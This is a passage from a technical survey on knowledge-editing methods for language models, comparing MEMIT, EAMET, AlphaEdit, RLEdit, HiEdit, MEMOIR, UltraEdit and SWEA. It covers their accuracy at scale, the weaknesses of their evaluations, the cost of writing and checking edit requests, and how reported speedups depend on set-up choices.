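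EAMET, the method of Dai and colleagues, changes the search for values. It adds a penalty that makes facts with similar keys end up with similar changes. If r₁ and r₂ are nearly the same, then 0.37r₁ + 0.28r₂ is close to 0.65r₁, and the mixing does much less harm. The two methods compare as follows on Llama-2-7B, in per cent of edits that worked:

| Facts in the batch | MEMIT, CounterFact | EAMET, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE | EAMET, zsRE |
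|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 97.9 | 84.3 | 95.5 |
| 5,000 | 28.8 | 94.4 | 82.5 | 93.2 |
| 10,000 | 25.0 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 |

Combining these scores with the running times gives the time spent per working fact. On CounterFact, MEMIT's time rises from 6.6 seconds in a batch of 100 to 23 seconds in a batch of 10,000. EAMET's stays at about 6.6 seconds in a batch of 10,000.

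EAMET becomes harder to run as the number of facts grows. It compares each new value with those already found, so its searches have to run in order and a developer can't simply split them across 67 GPUs. It also computes the similarity of every pair of keys. For 10,000 facts, that is 100 million numbers, or 0.4 GB at four bytes each. For a million facts, it is 4 TB, so a developer would have to restrict the comparison to the closest keys.

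MEMIT's steep decline on CounterFact is also partly due to the test prompts and the model being edited. Each CounterFact prompt began with a short, unrelated opening. At 1,000 facts, MEMIT scored 50.0% with these openings and 86.8% without them. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored 93.8% at 10,000 facts even with the openings, 0.1 points below EAMET.

Dai and colleagues attribute such differences to how well each model separates its keys, but their own figures don't quite support this. Falcon-7B had by far the highest average key similarity, 0.19, yet MEMIT scored 89.2% on it. The evidence within a single model is better. CounterFact has many prompts about the twin cities of different places, all worded almost identically. These facts have very similar keys in Llama-2-7B, and MEMIT failed on nearly all of them. EAMET did much better, though part of its general advantage comes from which layers it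 edits. Its CounterFact score fell from 89.1% to 77.6% when it edited layers 4 to 8 instead of its usual 3 and 4.

Editing can damage a model even when the edits succeed. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT had an efficacy of 90.1%, but the model's scores on six language tasks had changed by an average of 0.27, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. With EAMET, efficacy was nearly the same and the scores changed by an average of 0.08.

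### Batches and single edits

For sequential editing, the number of facts alone doesn't predict the outcome. It also depends on how many facts go into each update. RLEdit's experiments wrote 8,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B in 400 batches of 20. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, wrote the same number into the same model one at a time. The efficacy scores, in per cent, were:

| Editor | Batches of 20 | One at a time |
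|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 81.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| ROME | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 |

AlphaEdit looks almost as good as RLEdit in one column but useless in the other. The unedited model scored 36.6% in the HiEdit tests, so 8,000 single AlphaEdit edits made it worse at the edited questions.

The two studies seem to use the same measure. HiEdit scores an answer by whether its tokens are the model's most probable ones, follows the RLEdit paper in this definition, and ran the other editors with the code published for AlphaEdit and RLEdit. The two studies drew their facts separately, so small differences between their scores mean little. ROME edits one fact at a time in both set-ups, so its two scores give an idea of the remaining noise. They differ by less than three points, while AlphaEdit's differ by 71.

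The likely reason is the number of updates, 400 versus 8,000. AlphaEdit protects ordinary text only approximately, so each update adds a little more error. Each search for a value also starts from a model that earlier edits have disturbed. In the MEMOIR tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 84% after 1,000 single edits to 2% after 7,000.

Larger batches don't always help, however. When Dai and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-2-7B, efficacy fell from 49.1% with batches of 100 to 39.1% with batches of 500. On zsRE, it fell only from 95.8% to 94.5%. Larger batches mean fewer updates and so less accumulated error, but more keys interfere with each other within each update. With EAMET's search for values, AlphaEdit scored over 96% on CounterFact at every batch size, which suggests that interference between keys caused most of the loss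 in this test.

A developer who receives new facts over time can still get the quality of one large batch. MEMIT runs all its searches on the unedited model, so their results stay valid and can be saved. Each month, the developer could start from the original weights, run searches only for the new facts, and solve for old and new facts together. With 9,000 old facts and 1,000 new ones, the new searches would take about 93 minutes and the remaining steps about 32, at the speeds Dai and colleagues measured. Repeating all 10,000 searches would take 16 hours.

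Such rebuilding is too slow for a correction that has to go live within minutes, the case HiEdit addresses. HiEdit builds on RLEdit by adding a second hypernetwork that selects which weight matrices to change for each fact. On zsRE, it selects six of twelve matrices in Llama-3-8B. Its reward compares the result with that of editing all twelve, so it learns to leave out matrices whose edits do more harm than good.

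After 8,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, HiEdit's efficacy was 82.1%, barely higher than RLEdit's. Its advantage was larger for facts edited earlier. On the first 500 edits, HiEdit averaged 75.2% over the edit prompts and their paraphrases, compared with 70.7% for RLEdit. On Gemma-2-9B, overall efficacy was 82.1% for HiEdit and 69.1% for RLEdit.

Wang and colleagues compared the matrices HiEdit chose with six chosen at random. Random choice gave an efficacy of 80% to 81%, so the choice of matrices made little difference to whether an edit worked, much as Hase and colleagues had found for single layers. The choice mattered more for unrelated questions, where random choice scored 30% to 34% and HiEdit, with the same kind of hypernetwork, scored 42%.

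After 8,000 edits on CounterFact, most edits failed a strict test that requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. HiEdit succeeded on 31.7%, RLEdit on 27.9% and AlphaEdit on 11.6%. Under the usual test, which only requires the model to rate the new answer as more likely than the old one, all three scored between 66% and 73%, and AlphaEdit scored highest.

### MEMOIR at 15,000 edits

MEMOIR gives the clearest comparison between weight editing and separate memories over a long series of single edits. The tests used zsRE facts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are in per cent:

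| Method | Edit prompts, 1,000 edits | 7,000 | 15,000 | Paraphrases, 15,000 | Unrelated questions, 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 94 | 92 | 87 | 78 | 98 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 99 | 28 | 100 |
| WISE | 66 | 59 | 43 | 41 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

GRACE again fails on reworded questions. Its 28% score on them is probably no better than no editing, since the unedited Llama-3-8B scored 36% in the HiEdit tests. WISE leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but its copied matrix runs out of room for edits.

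MEMOIR also has a fixed capacity, and its masks only partly separate the facts. Each mask covers 29% of the columns, so after 15,000 edits the average column has been used in about 4,300 of them. This overlap may explain the slow decline from 94% to 87%. Older edits still survive fairly well. After 1,000 edits, the model answered about 90% of the first hundred correctly, compared with 71% for AlphaEdit.

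As the list of masks grows, a question about something else is more likely to match one by accident. MEMOIR's score on unrelated questions fell from 100% at 1,000 edits to 99% at 7,000 and 98% at 15,000. If false matches caused this loss and each stored mask is equally likely to produce one, the chance per mask is about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, 13% of unrelated questions would wrongly match a mask with 100,000 facts stored, and about 74% would with a million. These figures are rough because the scores are rounded. A developer could raise the threshold to prevent false matches, but MEMOIR would then miss more paraphrases.

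### The dispute over very large counts

UltraEdit reports 2 million edits with stable accuracy, the largest published claim. Its tests at that size covered the edited facts but not the model's general abilities. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) tested general abilities and found that they fall sharply beyond 20,000 edits with both UltraEdit and RLEdit. The paper's own method, LocFT-BF, reaches 100,000 edits. It fine-tunes a small part of the model and goes over all the facts several times in small batches, as ordinary training does, instead of finishing each fact before starting the next. StableEdit (May 2026) reports 500,000 edits and explains why running normalisation, the rescaling that UltraEdit uses, helps with long sequences of edits.

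The two-key example gives one reason why it might help. Suppose the keys have a similarity of 0.9 only because both contain the same large component, the average of all keys. Subtracting a running average removes this component and leaves two small remainders, which can be at right angles. If they are, an edit built on the remainder of key 2 has no effect on the output for key 1. But each remainder is about a third as long as the full key, so the weights must change about three times as much for the same effect. The edits interfere less with each other, but the larger changes could disturb the rest of the model. This would be consistent with a model recalling its edits but losing other abilities, though the calculation doesn't prove that this happens in UltraEdit.

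UltraEdit's stable accuracy is therefore compatible with the decline in general abilities, since the two measure different things. The MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B showed the same combination at 10,000 facts. A matrix with 14,336 columns has room for exact values for less than 1% of two million edits, so the edits can't work as separate entries in a lookup table. The accuracy must depend on patterns that many facts share, or on a test that gives credit for partly correct answers. When Gu and colleagues removed teacher forcing, UltraEdit's efficacy dropped by about a third.

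The results for RLEdit are also consistent if we account for batch size. In RLEdit's own paper, general abilities stayed close to the original model's after 3,000 edits in batches of 100. In the HiEdit tests, which made one edit at a time, the earlier editors' scores on most tasks dropped sharply after 5,000 edits. HiEdit stayed close to the unedited model on most tasks at 10,000 edits and still did well at 20,000. A limit of around 20,000 edits for RLEdit is plausible if the edits are made in batches, but too high if they are made one at a time.

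StableEdit's 500,000 edits are harder to reconcile with the findings on UltraEdit. If running normalisation were enough to protect a model's general abilities, models edited with UltraEdit should not have lost them after 20,000 edits. Either StableEdit does something else that protects them, or the two results come from different tests. WikiBigEdit, with its half a million real changes, would be a suitable common test. At 40P operations per edit, writing 500,000 facts into a 7-billion-parameter model with UltraEdit takes under two hours of arithmetic on an A6000, so compute would not prevent running this test with a check of general abilities every 20,000 edits.

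## Who writes the requests and checks the results

Published editing times cover only the period from a finished request to the changed weights. They leave out the time people spend deciding what the model should answer, putting that in the form the editor needs, and checking whether the edit worked. People also spend time labelling preferences, labelling data for probes and reading circuits, but the labour behind an edit is easier to overlook because benchmarks supply both the requests and the tests.

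### What an edit request contains

Yang and colleagues built their question set, QAEdit, from existing collections of questions and answers. One of its 19,249 entries looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "To whom was Grete Stern married?" |
| New answer | "Horacio Coppola" |
| Subject | "Grete Stern" |
| Paraphrase | "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" |
| Unrelated question | "When was the clock tower built in London?" |
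| Its answer | "1859" |

Testing any edit properly takes all of these fields except the subject. Making the edit takes fewer, and methods differ in what they need:

| Method | For each fact | Once per model |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Prompt, marked subject, new answer | Ordinary text for the covariance matrix |
| MEND, RLEdit | Prompt, new answer | Example edits with paraphrases and unrelated questions |
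| MEMOIR | Prompt, new answer | 100 unrelated prompts |
| GRACE, UltraEdit | Prompt, new answer | Nothing |
| Retrieved note | A sentence | Nothing |

ROME and its successors need the subject because they take the key from its last token. Hypernetworks don't need it, but training them can require writing many example edits. In the *UltraEdit* experiments (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), RLEdit had as many training examples as edits, so 20,000 edits required 20,000 further examples.

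Researchers get the requests and tests from a dataset file. In ZsRE, people wrote the paraphrases. CounterFact also lists the old answer, which its scoring compares with the new one. A company correcting facts about its own products has no such file and must write its own requests and tests. If writing and testing one request takes an employee ten minutes, it costs $4.40 at the fact-checkers' rate of about $26 an hour, compared with 0.4 cents for MEMIT's 5.8 seconds on a GPU.

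### One edit can change dozens of facts

Suppose a developer changes Anna's mother from Beth to Clara, who has two other children, three siblings and two living parents. If each direction of a relation counts separately, the edit implies 15 further facts:

- Clara has a child called Anna (1 fact).
- Anna and Clara's other two children are siblings (4).
- Clara's siblings are Anna's aunts and uncles, and Anna is their niece (6).
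- Clara's parents are Anna's grandparents, and Anna is their granddaughter (4).

If Beth's family is the same size, up to 15 old facts also stop being true. The exact number depends on details that aren't in the request. For example, if Beth's son has the same father as Anna, he is still Anna's half-brother.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits with an average of 19 to 27 test questions each, depending on the kind of edit. It covers only facts within two steps of the edited one. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, it tests the following:

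| Kind of test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas Carminowe |
| Other names | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Nicholas Carminowe |
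| Other objects | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Prince still has the same mother |

Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program filled them in from Wikidata. This produced about 98,000 questions, or 1,800 per relation. The human work grows with the number of relations rather than the number of facts, because a rule for "mother" applies to everyone. Because the expected answers come from Wikidata, they may be incomplete or out of date.

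The evaluation was lenient in one respect, since it included only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the kind of edit. They did well on other names for the subject but often failed on logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, 53.8% of the logical consequences held for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects average 115 facts in Wikidata and random ones 13, so editing a popular subject probably affects more of what the model has learned. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA-7B.

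Failures are also hard to find automatically. Cohen and colleagues labelled 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA-7B by hand and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In the rest it gave a new wrong answer, unrelated text or a reply such as "unknown". A program that searches for the old answer would therefore miss about four in five failures.

Later gains have come mainly from keeping the fact in text. In tests by Ren and colleagues, for instance, the retrieval system SCR did far better than AlphaEdit on questions whose answers follow from an edit. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) instead uses logical rules to work out the implied facts and edits those too. For Anna's new family, this would mean 16 edits instead of one, which would take 93 seconds with MEMIT.

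Average scores on RippleEdits need careful interpretation, because many of the questions concern facts that an edit should leave unchanged, and an unedited model gets those right. When Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, searched generated answers for the expected text, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than with any of the four editors they tried.

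### How teacher forcing raises the score

Because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, an early mistake in an answer can't cause later ones. Suppose the answer has four tokens, and the edited model gets each one right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. A test that counts correct tokens scores the model at 80%. A user, who can't supply the correct tokens, gets the whole answer 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. The gap grows with the length of the answer and disappears for answers of one token.

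An example from the UltraEdit paper seems to show this. The target was "plouguin", a place in Brittany, and the recorded output was "Saintouguin". The model apparently began with "Saint", but the test then supplied the correct beginning, and the model completed the name from there. Such an answer can earn partial credit even though it is not the name requested.

Teacher forcing also ends the answer at the right length, so the test never includes what the model would have written next. Yang and colleagues separated these effects by changing one part of the test at a time. They used single edits to Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are in per cent:

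| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 8 points, while letting the model stop by itself lowers it by 23. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, but fixing teacher forcing alone would clearly leave much of the score inflation in place. Many edited models give the right answer and then keep generating text. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen over and over, and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count repetition as an error, which is strict, since a user could still learn the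 name from the first answer.

Averaged over all methods and three models, efficacy also fell on older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. QAEdit's harder questions therefore explain only a small part of the fall to 38.9% on that benchmark.

### The scoring method can change the ranking

Pohl and colleagues scored the same edits in three ways. These are their results for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 facts per batch, in per cent:

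| Scoring | MEMIT | Facts in the prompt | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | 86.6 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Share of answer tokens ranked first | 31.2 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| New answer appears in the generated text | 46.2 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT leads only under the first method, which is CounterFact's own. A developer who needs the model to write the new answer would do better to put the facts in the prompt, at least for a batch this small.

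Searching generated text also produces errors. Asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The search found "Rome" and counted the answer as correct. Pohl and colleagues had people rate 200 answers to measure such mistakes. The text search matched their ratings on 88% to 92% of answers, depending on the benchmark. A judge model with 32 billion parameters matched them on 90% to 96%, but one with 7 billion did worse than the text search, at 63% to 76%.

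Judging also costs money. Gu and colleagues limited their model-judged tests of UltraEdit to ZsRE because of API expenses, and ran none after two million edits. The tests they did run changed the order of the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Editor | Usual score (%) | Judged score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 91.3 | 47.1 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 58.5 |

A complete test would be expensive. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of the cost of checking misinformation, uses a price of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If one judgement takes 500 tokens, it costs 0.15 cents, so judging three answers for each of two million facts would cost $9,000 per edited model. But a random sample of 2,000 facts would cost $9 and estimate efficacy to within about two percentage points, so expense alone doesn't explain why the test is missing.

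### What it costs to check one claim

A judge only compares an answer with a target somebody has already supplied. Checking that the target is true is a separate job. The fact-checkers who charged $3.96 per biography cost roughly 23 cents per claim, assuming 17 claims per biography.

Automatic checking can be far cheaper than human checking. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports $0.95 per 1,000 claims, about 1/240 of the human price. Its program splits a report into single claims and looks for the source of each. If a sentence has no citation, the program finds an earlier sentence it depends on and uses that sentence's citation. A language model then decides whether the source supports the claim.

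This price applies only when the source is already at hand. If a program has to search the web for it, *VEX-Bench* puts the cost at 2.5 cents per search, and searches make up about two thirds of the total checking cost. Checking a claim with one search would therefore cost about 3.75 cents, a sixth of the human price. A developer who records a source with every edit request avoids most of that cost.

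Some of the cheap verdicts are also wrong. Han and colleagues report two accuracy figures, and at the higher one, 88.5%, a program would get 115 of 1,000 claims wrong. Some checkers also fail to find claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports an evaluation, costing roughly $300, in which GPT-4o found nothing to check in about 29% of the texts.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation checking, found that agents with search tools cost two to five times as much as a single model call without a matching gain in accuracy. It recommends using language models mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews what they flag. Reviewing 150 flagged claims by hand would cost about $35, compared with $233 for checking all 1,000.

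### What language models can take over

Language models can now do most of the writing. For QAEdit, GPT-4 picked out the subjects and wrote the paraphrases, some of which Yang and colleagues reviewed by hand. For UltraEdit's benchmark, GPT-4o-mini turned Wikidata triples into more than two million sets of questions, and Gu and colleagues spot-checked them.

An automatic test can't detect a target that is wrong in the source data, because the edit request and the test share the same target. One question in the UltraEdit benchmark asks for a place of birth and has the target "kuwet". Another asks for a country of citizenship and has the target "belgie". After the edit, the model answered "belgie", and the test counted this as a success.

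Requests that are sound individually can also conflict when combined. Each entry in *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of questions that need several facts, contains one or more edits and the answer that should follow from them. One entry makes the football coach Fernando Santos British and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, so the head of state of Santos's country should be Mnangagwa. This answer becomes wrong if another entry names a different British head of state. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts made the expected answers wrong in 998 of the 3,000 entries that researchers commonly use.

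A program can find conflicts between edits by recomputing every answer from the full set, but a person has to decide which of two contradictory requests the developer meant. A person also has to decide which answers each change should affect. After Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami, for example, a question about his current team needs a new answer, but a question about his team in 2022 should still get the old one.

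People can check a sample of what the models write. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of their test questions and found that all of them made sense. By the formula for probe thresholds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the questions are faulty. If a sample of 200 from two million requests gave the same result, up to 30,000 requests could be faulty. Reading all two million at a minute each would take 33,000 hours, but a developer with 300 important corrections could read every request in five hours.

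## What the reported speedups assume

A reported speedup is the ratio of two times, and both depend on the researchers' choices. They decide whether to count set-up time, how many facts share that set-up, which older method to compare with, and which GPU, model and batch size to use. Different reasonable choices can change the ratio a hundredfold, even when the editing methods themselves stay the same.

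### The same editor at different numbers of facts

For MEMIT, we can work out how the time per fact depends on N, the number of facts. Let S be 144,000 seconds, the 40 hours that Gupta and colleagues report for preparing Llama-2-7B, and let m be 5.8 seconds, the average that Dai and colleagues measured in a batch of 10,000 facts. A second version uses 0.4% of the usual text sample, slightly more than Gupta and colleagues recommend. If the time shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens, S falls to 576 seconds. The total time per fact, in seconds, is then:

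| Facts sharing the set-up | Full sample (S = 144,000) | Small sample (S = 576) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144,006 | 582 |
| 100 | 1,446 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The set-up takes as long as the editing when N = S/m, which is about 25,000 facts with the full sample and about 100 with the small one.

S and m come from different papers, which used different GPUs, an A6000 for S and an H800 for m. If the H800 prepared the model ten times as fast, S would be 14,400 seconds and the break-even point would be about 2,500 facts. The 576 seconds may also be too low, because the time needed to load the model and invert the matrices doesn't shrink with the sample.

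Suppose that a new editor needs no set-up and takes 0.2 seconds per fact. It is 720,000 times faster than MEMIT on the full sample for one fact, 7,200 times faster for a hundred, 101 times faster for ten thousand and 30 times faster for a million. It is 58 times faster than MEMIT on the small sample for a hundred facts and 29 times faster for ten thousand. All these speedups are correct, but the figure for a million facts would badly mislead a developer who has a hundred.

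### Four speedups for RLEdit

Li and colleagues give three figures for RLEdit's running time as a share of other methods', and their zsRE results table yields a fourth. They ran everything on one 80 GB A100, with the models in half precision.

| Comparison | Share of the other methods' time | Speedup | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2.11% | 47 | "Most approaches" |
| Main results | 4% | 25 | 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20, set-up included |
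| Efficiency test | 1.14% | 88 | 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100, against locate-then-edit methods |
| AlphaEdit on zsRE | 3.6% | 28 | 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20, set-up included |

The last figure is the easiest to check. RLEdit took 0.2224 seconds per edit and AlphaEdit took 6.1831. In the same table, RLEdit's speedup varies widely with the baseline: 1.5 times over fine-tuning, 4.4 over MEND, 12 over ROME and 37 over DAFNet, another hypernetwork editor. The eleven baselines average 4.98 seconds per edit, 22 times RLEdit's time, which is close to the 25-fold speedup in the main results.

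Most of these baselines are poor comparisons because they failed at the task. On Llama-3-8B, only AlphaEdit came close to RLEdit's efficacy, so the 28-fold speedup over AlphaEdit is the most useful of the four for that model and dataset.

The 47-fold speedup in the abstract doesn't match any single baseline in the table. Even the slowest, a version of MALMEN that retrains its hypernetwork during editing, took only 42 times as long as RLEdit. The figure may come from the longer run of more than 20,000 edits, in which RLEdit took 0.17 seconds per edit. If so, the other methods averaged about 8 seconds per edit.

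The 88-fold speedup in the efficiency test probably excludes set-up time. Li and colleagues timed the methods with and without set-up, and report that training the hypernetwork took 0.145 seconds per edit. If the speedup included this training, the locate-then-edit methods must have taken at least 12.7 seconds per edit, about twice as long as in the main table. If it didn't, subtracting the training time from RLEdit's 0.2224 seconds leaves about 0.08 seconds, which implies 6.8 seconds for the other methods. That is much closer to the 6.1 to 6.7 seconds that MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two similar editors took on zsRE. The two runs had different batch sizes, so this is only a rough check.

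### The missing hours of covariance

Li and colleagues report that AlphaEdit takes 6.18 seconds per edit, including set-up. That is hard to reconcile with the usual preparation, which takes forty hours. Spread over 8,000 edits, the preparation alone would take 18 seconds per edit, nearly three times the reported total.

This is probably because their preparation took far less time. They used an A100, which is faster than the A6000 that took 40 hours, and they don't report how many tokens they used. Kwon and colleagues ran a single pass in about 15 minutes on an A100. Spread over 8,000 edits, a pass like that would add only 0.11 seconds per edit. That would leave 6.07 seconds for AlphaEdit's editing, near the 5.8 that Dai and colleagues measured for MEMIT. Loading a published covariance file would take even less time.

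The speedup depends heavily on AlphaEdit's preparation time. With the full 40 hours, AlphaEdit would have taken about 24 seconds per edit and RLEdit would have been 108 times faster, compared with 28 times faster when preparation takes 15 minutes. The lower figure in the table may therefore favor AlphaEdit.

Unlike the time needed to compute a covariance matrix, RLEdit's set-up time can grow with the number of facts. Training takes 0.145 seconds per edit, about two thirds of RLEdit's total time. If a developer trains it on as many examples as there are edits, as Gu and colleagues did, the training time belongs in m as much as in S. At that rate, training for a million facts takes 40 hours, as long as computing the full covariance for Llama-2-7B. A hypernetwork trained on a fixed number of examples would avoid this growth, but its quality on a much longer sequence of edits would have to be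 tested separately.

### Settings, failed runs and lower quality

RLEdit's reported times exclude the search for good settings. Li and colleagues chose different layers for different models and datasets. In Llama-3-8B, they edited matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24 for zsRE, and in layers 22 to 30 for CounterFact. They also varied the size of the hypernetwork and the weight given to unrelated answers. A developer with a new model and a new kind of fact would have to repeat some of this search, and each trial requires training and testing.

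Training can also fail. Li and colleagues divided 5,000 edits in seven ways, from 10 batches of 500 to 1,000 batches of five. They report that training becomes unstable and often fails to converge when updates are very frequent, while very large batches use a lot of GPU memory. A developer correcting facts as news arrives would want frequent small updates. An average over successful runs omits the time spent on failed ones.

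The speedup of 28 also assumes that both editors work equally well, which is roughly true on zsRE but less so on CounterFact. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and worked on 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 91.8% and 62.4% for RLEdit. A developer who needs edits to work when the facts are reworded could not simply switch to RLEdit, even though it is faster.

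Dividing the time per edit by the success rate gives a better measure, the time per successful edit. Given the speeds in Li and colleagues' table and the model-judged success rates on zsRE (47.1% for RLEdit, 58.5% for AlphaEdit), a successful edit takes 0.47 seconds with RLEdit and 10.6 seconds with AlphaEdit. By this measure RLEdit is still 22 times faster, down from 28.

### UltraEdit's sevenfold speedup

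Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit is more than seven times faster than the previous best method and uses a quarter of its GPU memory. They compared times over 20,000 zsRE edits, averaged across GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on a single A800 GPU, which is equivalent to an A100 when used alone. Most methods received 100 facts per update, but WISE received one at a time because its design requires it.

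The sevenfold speedup is most likely measured against RLEdit, which had the highest efficacy after UltraEdit in this test. RLEdit takes 0.17 seconds per edit, so UltraEdit would take about 0.024 seconds. AlphaEdit takes 6.18 seconds, about 250 times as long as UltraEdit, which fits Gu and colleagues' remark that most existing methods are several hundred times slower. If the baseline were AlphaEdit, UltraEdit would take 0.88 seconds per edit, and the run of two million edits would take 20 days rather than about 13 hours.

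If RLEdit is the baseline, UltraEdit's sevenfold speedup depends on whether RLEdit's time includes training the hypernetwork. Without training, RLEdit takes about 0.08 seconds per edit, which would make UltraEdit only about three times faster. The sevenfold speedup would apply to a developer who has to train a hypernetwork for a new model, but not to one who already has a suitable hypernetwork.

UltraEdit's speedup over RLEdit grows when we count only successful edits, unlike RLEdit's speedup over AlphaEdit. In the model-judged tests on Mistral-7B, UltraEdit succeeded on 24.5% of edits and RLEdit on 7.8%, so a sevenfold speedup becomes about 22-fold per successful edit. On Llama-3-8B, where the success rates are closer, it becomes about eightfold. But UltraEdit still failed on roughly three in four edits on Mistral, which is a bigger problem for a developer than either editor's speed.

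UltraEdit has little to tune. Gu and colleagues kept the learning rate the same throughout and mostly took the choice of layers from the RLEdit paper. This makes the comparison fair, but somebody still had to find those layers, and users would have to search for suitable layers in any model that the RLEdit paper doesn't cover.

The time saved is worth little money. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 20,000 edits cost about $0.34 with UltraEdit, $2.40 with RLEdit and $86 with AlphaEdit. Writing and testing the requests, at $4.40 each, would cost $88,000 in wages. Choosing UltraEdit over RLEdit would lower the total by about two dollars. The speed is more useful to a developer who wants to retry failed edits many times, or whose requests come from a program.

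### A quarter of the memory

The memory comparison used Mistral-7B and the same 20,000 edits. Gu and colleagues conclude that UltraEdit is the only current method that can edit a model of this size on a 24 GB consumer GPU.

Most of that memory holds the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7.25 billion parameters takes up 14.5 GB before any editing starts. If the other method used four times as much memory as UltraEdit and fitted on an 80 GB card, UltraEdit used at most 20 GB, or 5.5 GB more than the weights. The other method used at least 58 GB, or 43.5 GB more than the weights. Editing with the other method therefore took at least eight times as much extra memory, although its total was only four times as large.

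The weights of larger models limit how much memory UltraEdit can save. The 27-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues also edited needs 54 GB for its weights alone in half precision, so it doesn't fit on a 24 GB card with any editor. The memory saving is most useful for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, where it lets a developer use a consumer card instead of renting a larger one.

### SWEA and the baseline's set-up

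SWEA avoids the covariance matrix altogether because it doesn't change the model's weight matrices. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SWEA*, instead alter the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. For a new fact about Nvidia, the method works as follows:

1. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the new answer likely when the program adds it to the vectors for "Nvidia".
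2. A second calculation, with 20 steps of gradients, finds which numbers in the original vectors contribute most to the old answer. The program subtracts part of those numbers from the new vector.
3. The program stores the result under the exact sequence of tokens in the name.
4. Whenever a later prompt contains this sequence, the program adds the stored vector to it.

On 10,000 edits "from scratch", made on an A800, SWEA was faster than MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT that also takes attention into account:

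| Model | SWEA | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 14.86 | 28.46 | 40.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.46 | 33.31 | 48.84 |

The caption gives no unit, but the times are probably in hours. If they were in minutes, MEMIT would have taken 0.17 seconds per edit on GPT-J, but just searching for a value takes it about 2.4 seconds. SWEA is 1.9 times faster than MEMIT on GPT-J and 1.2 times faster on Llama-2-7B.

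Much of MEMIT's 28.46 hours on GPT-J probably went to preparation. Ten thousand searches at 2.4 seconds each take 6.7 hours, which leaves nearly 22. Computing the covariance on an A800 could plausibly take that long, since it takes 36 hours on an A6000. With the small text sample, preparation would take about ten minutes and MEMIT would finish in roughly seven hours, less than half of SWEA's time. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's 16 hours in the tests by Dai and colleagues are also shorter than SWEA's 27. These times come from different GPUs, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but SWEA seems to be faster only when MEMIT does the full preparation, which is no longer necessary.

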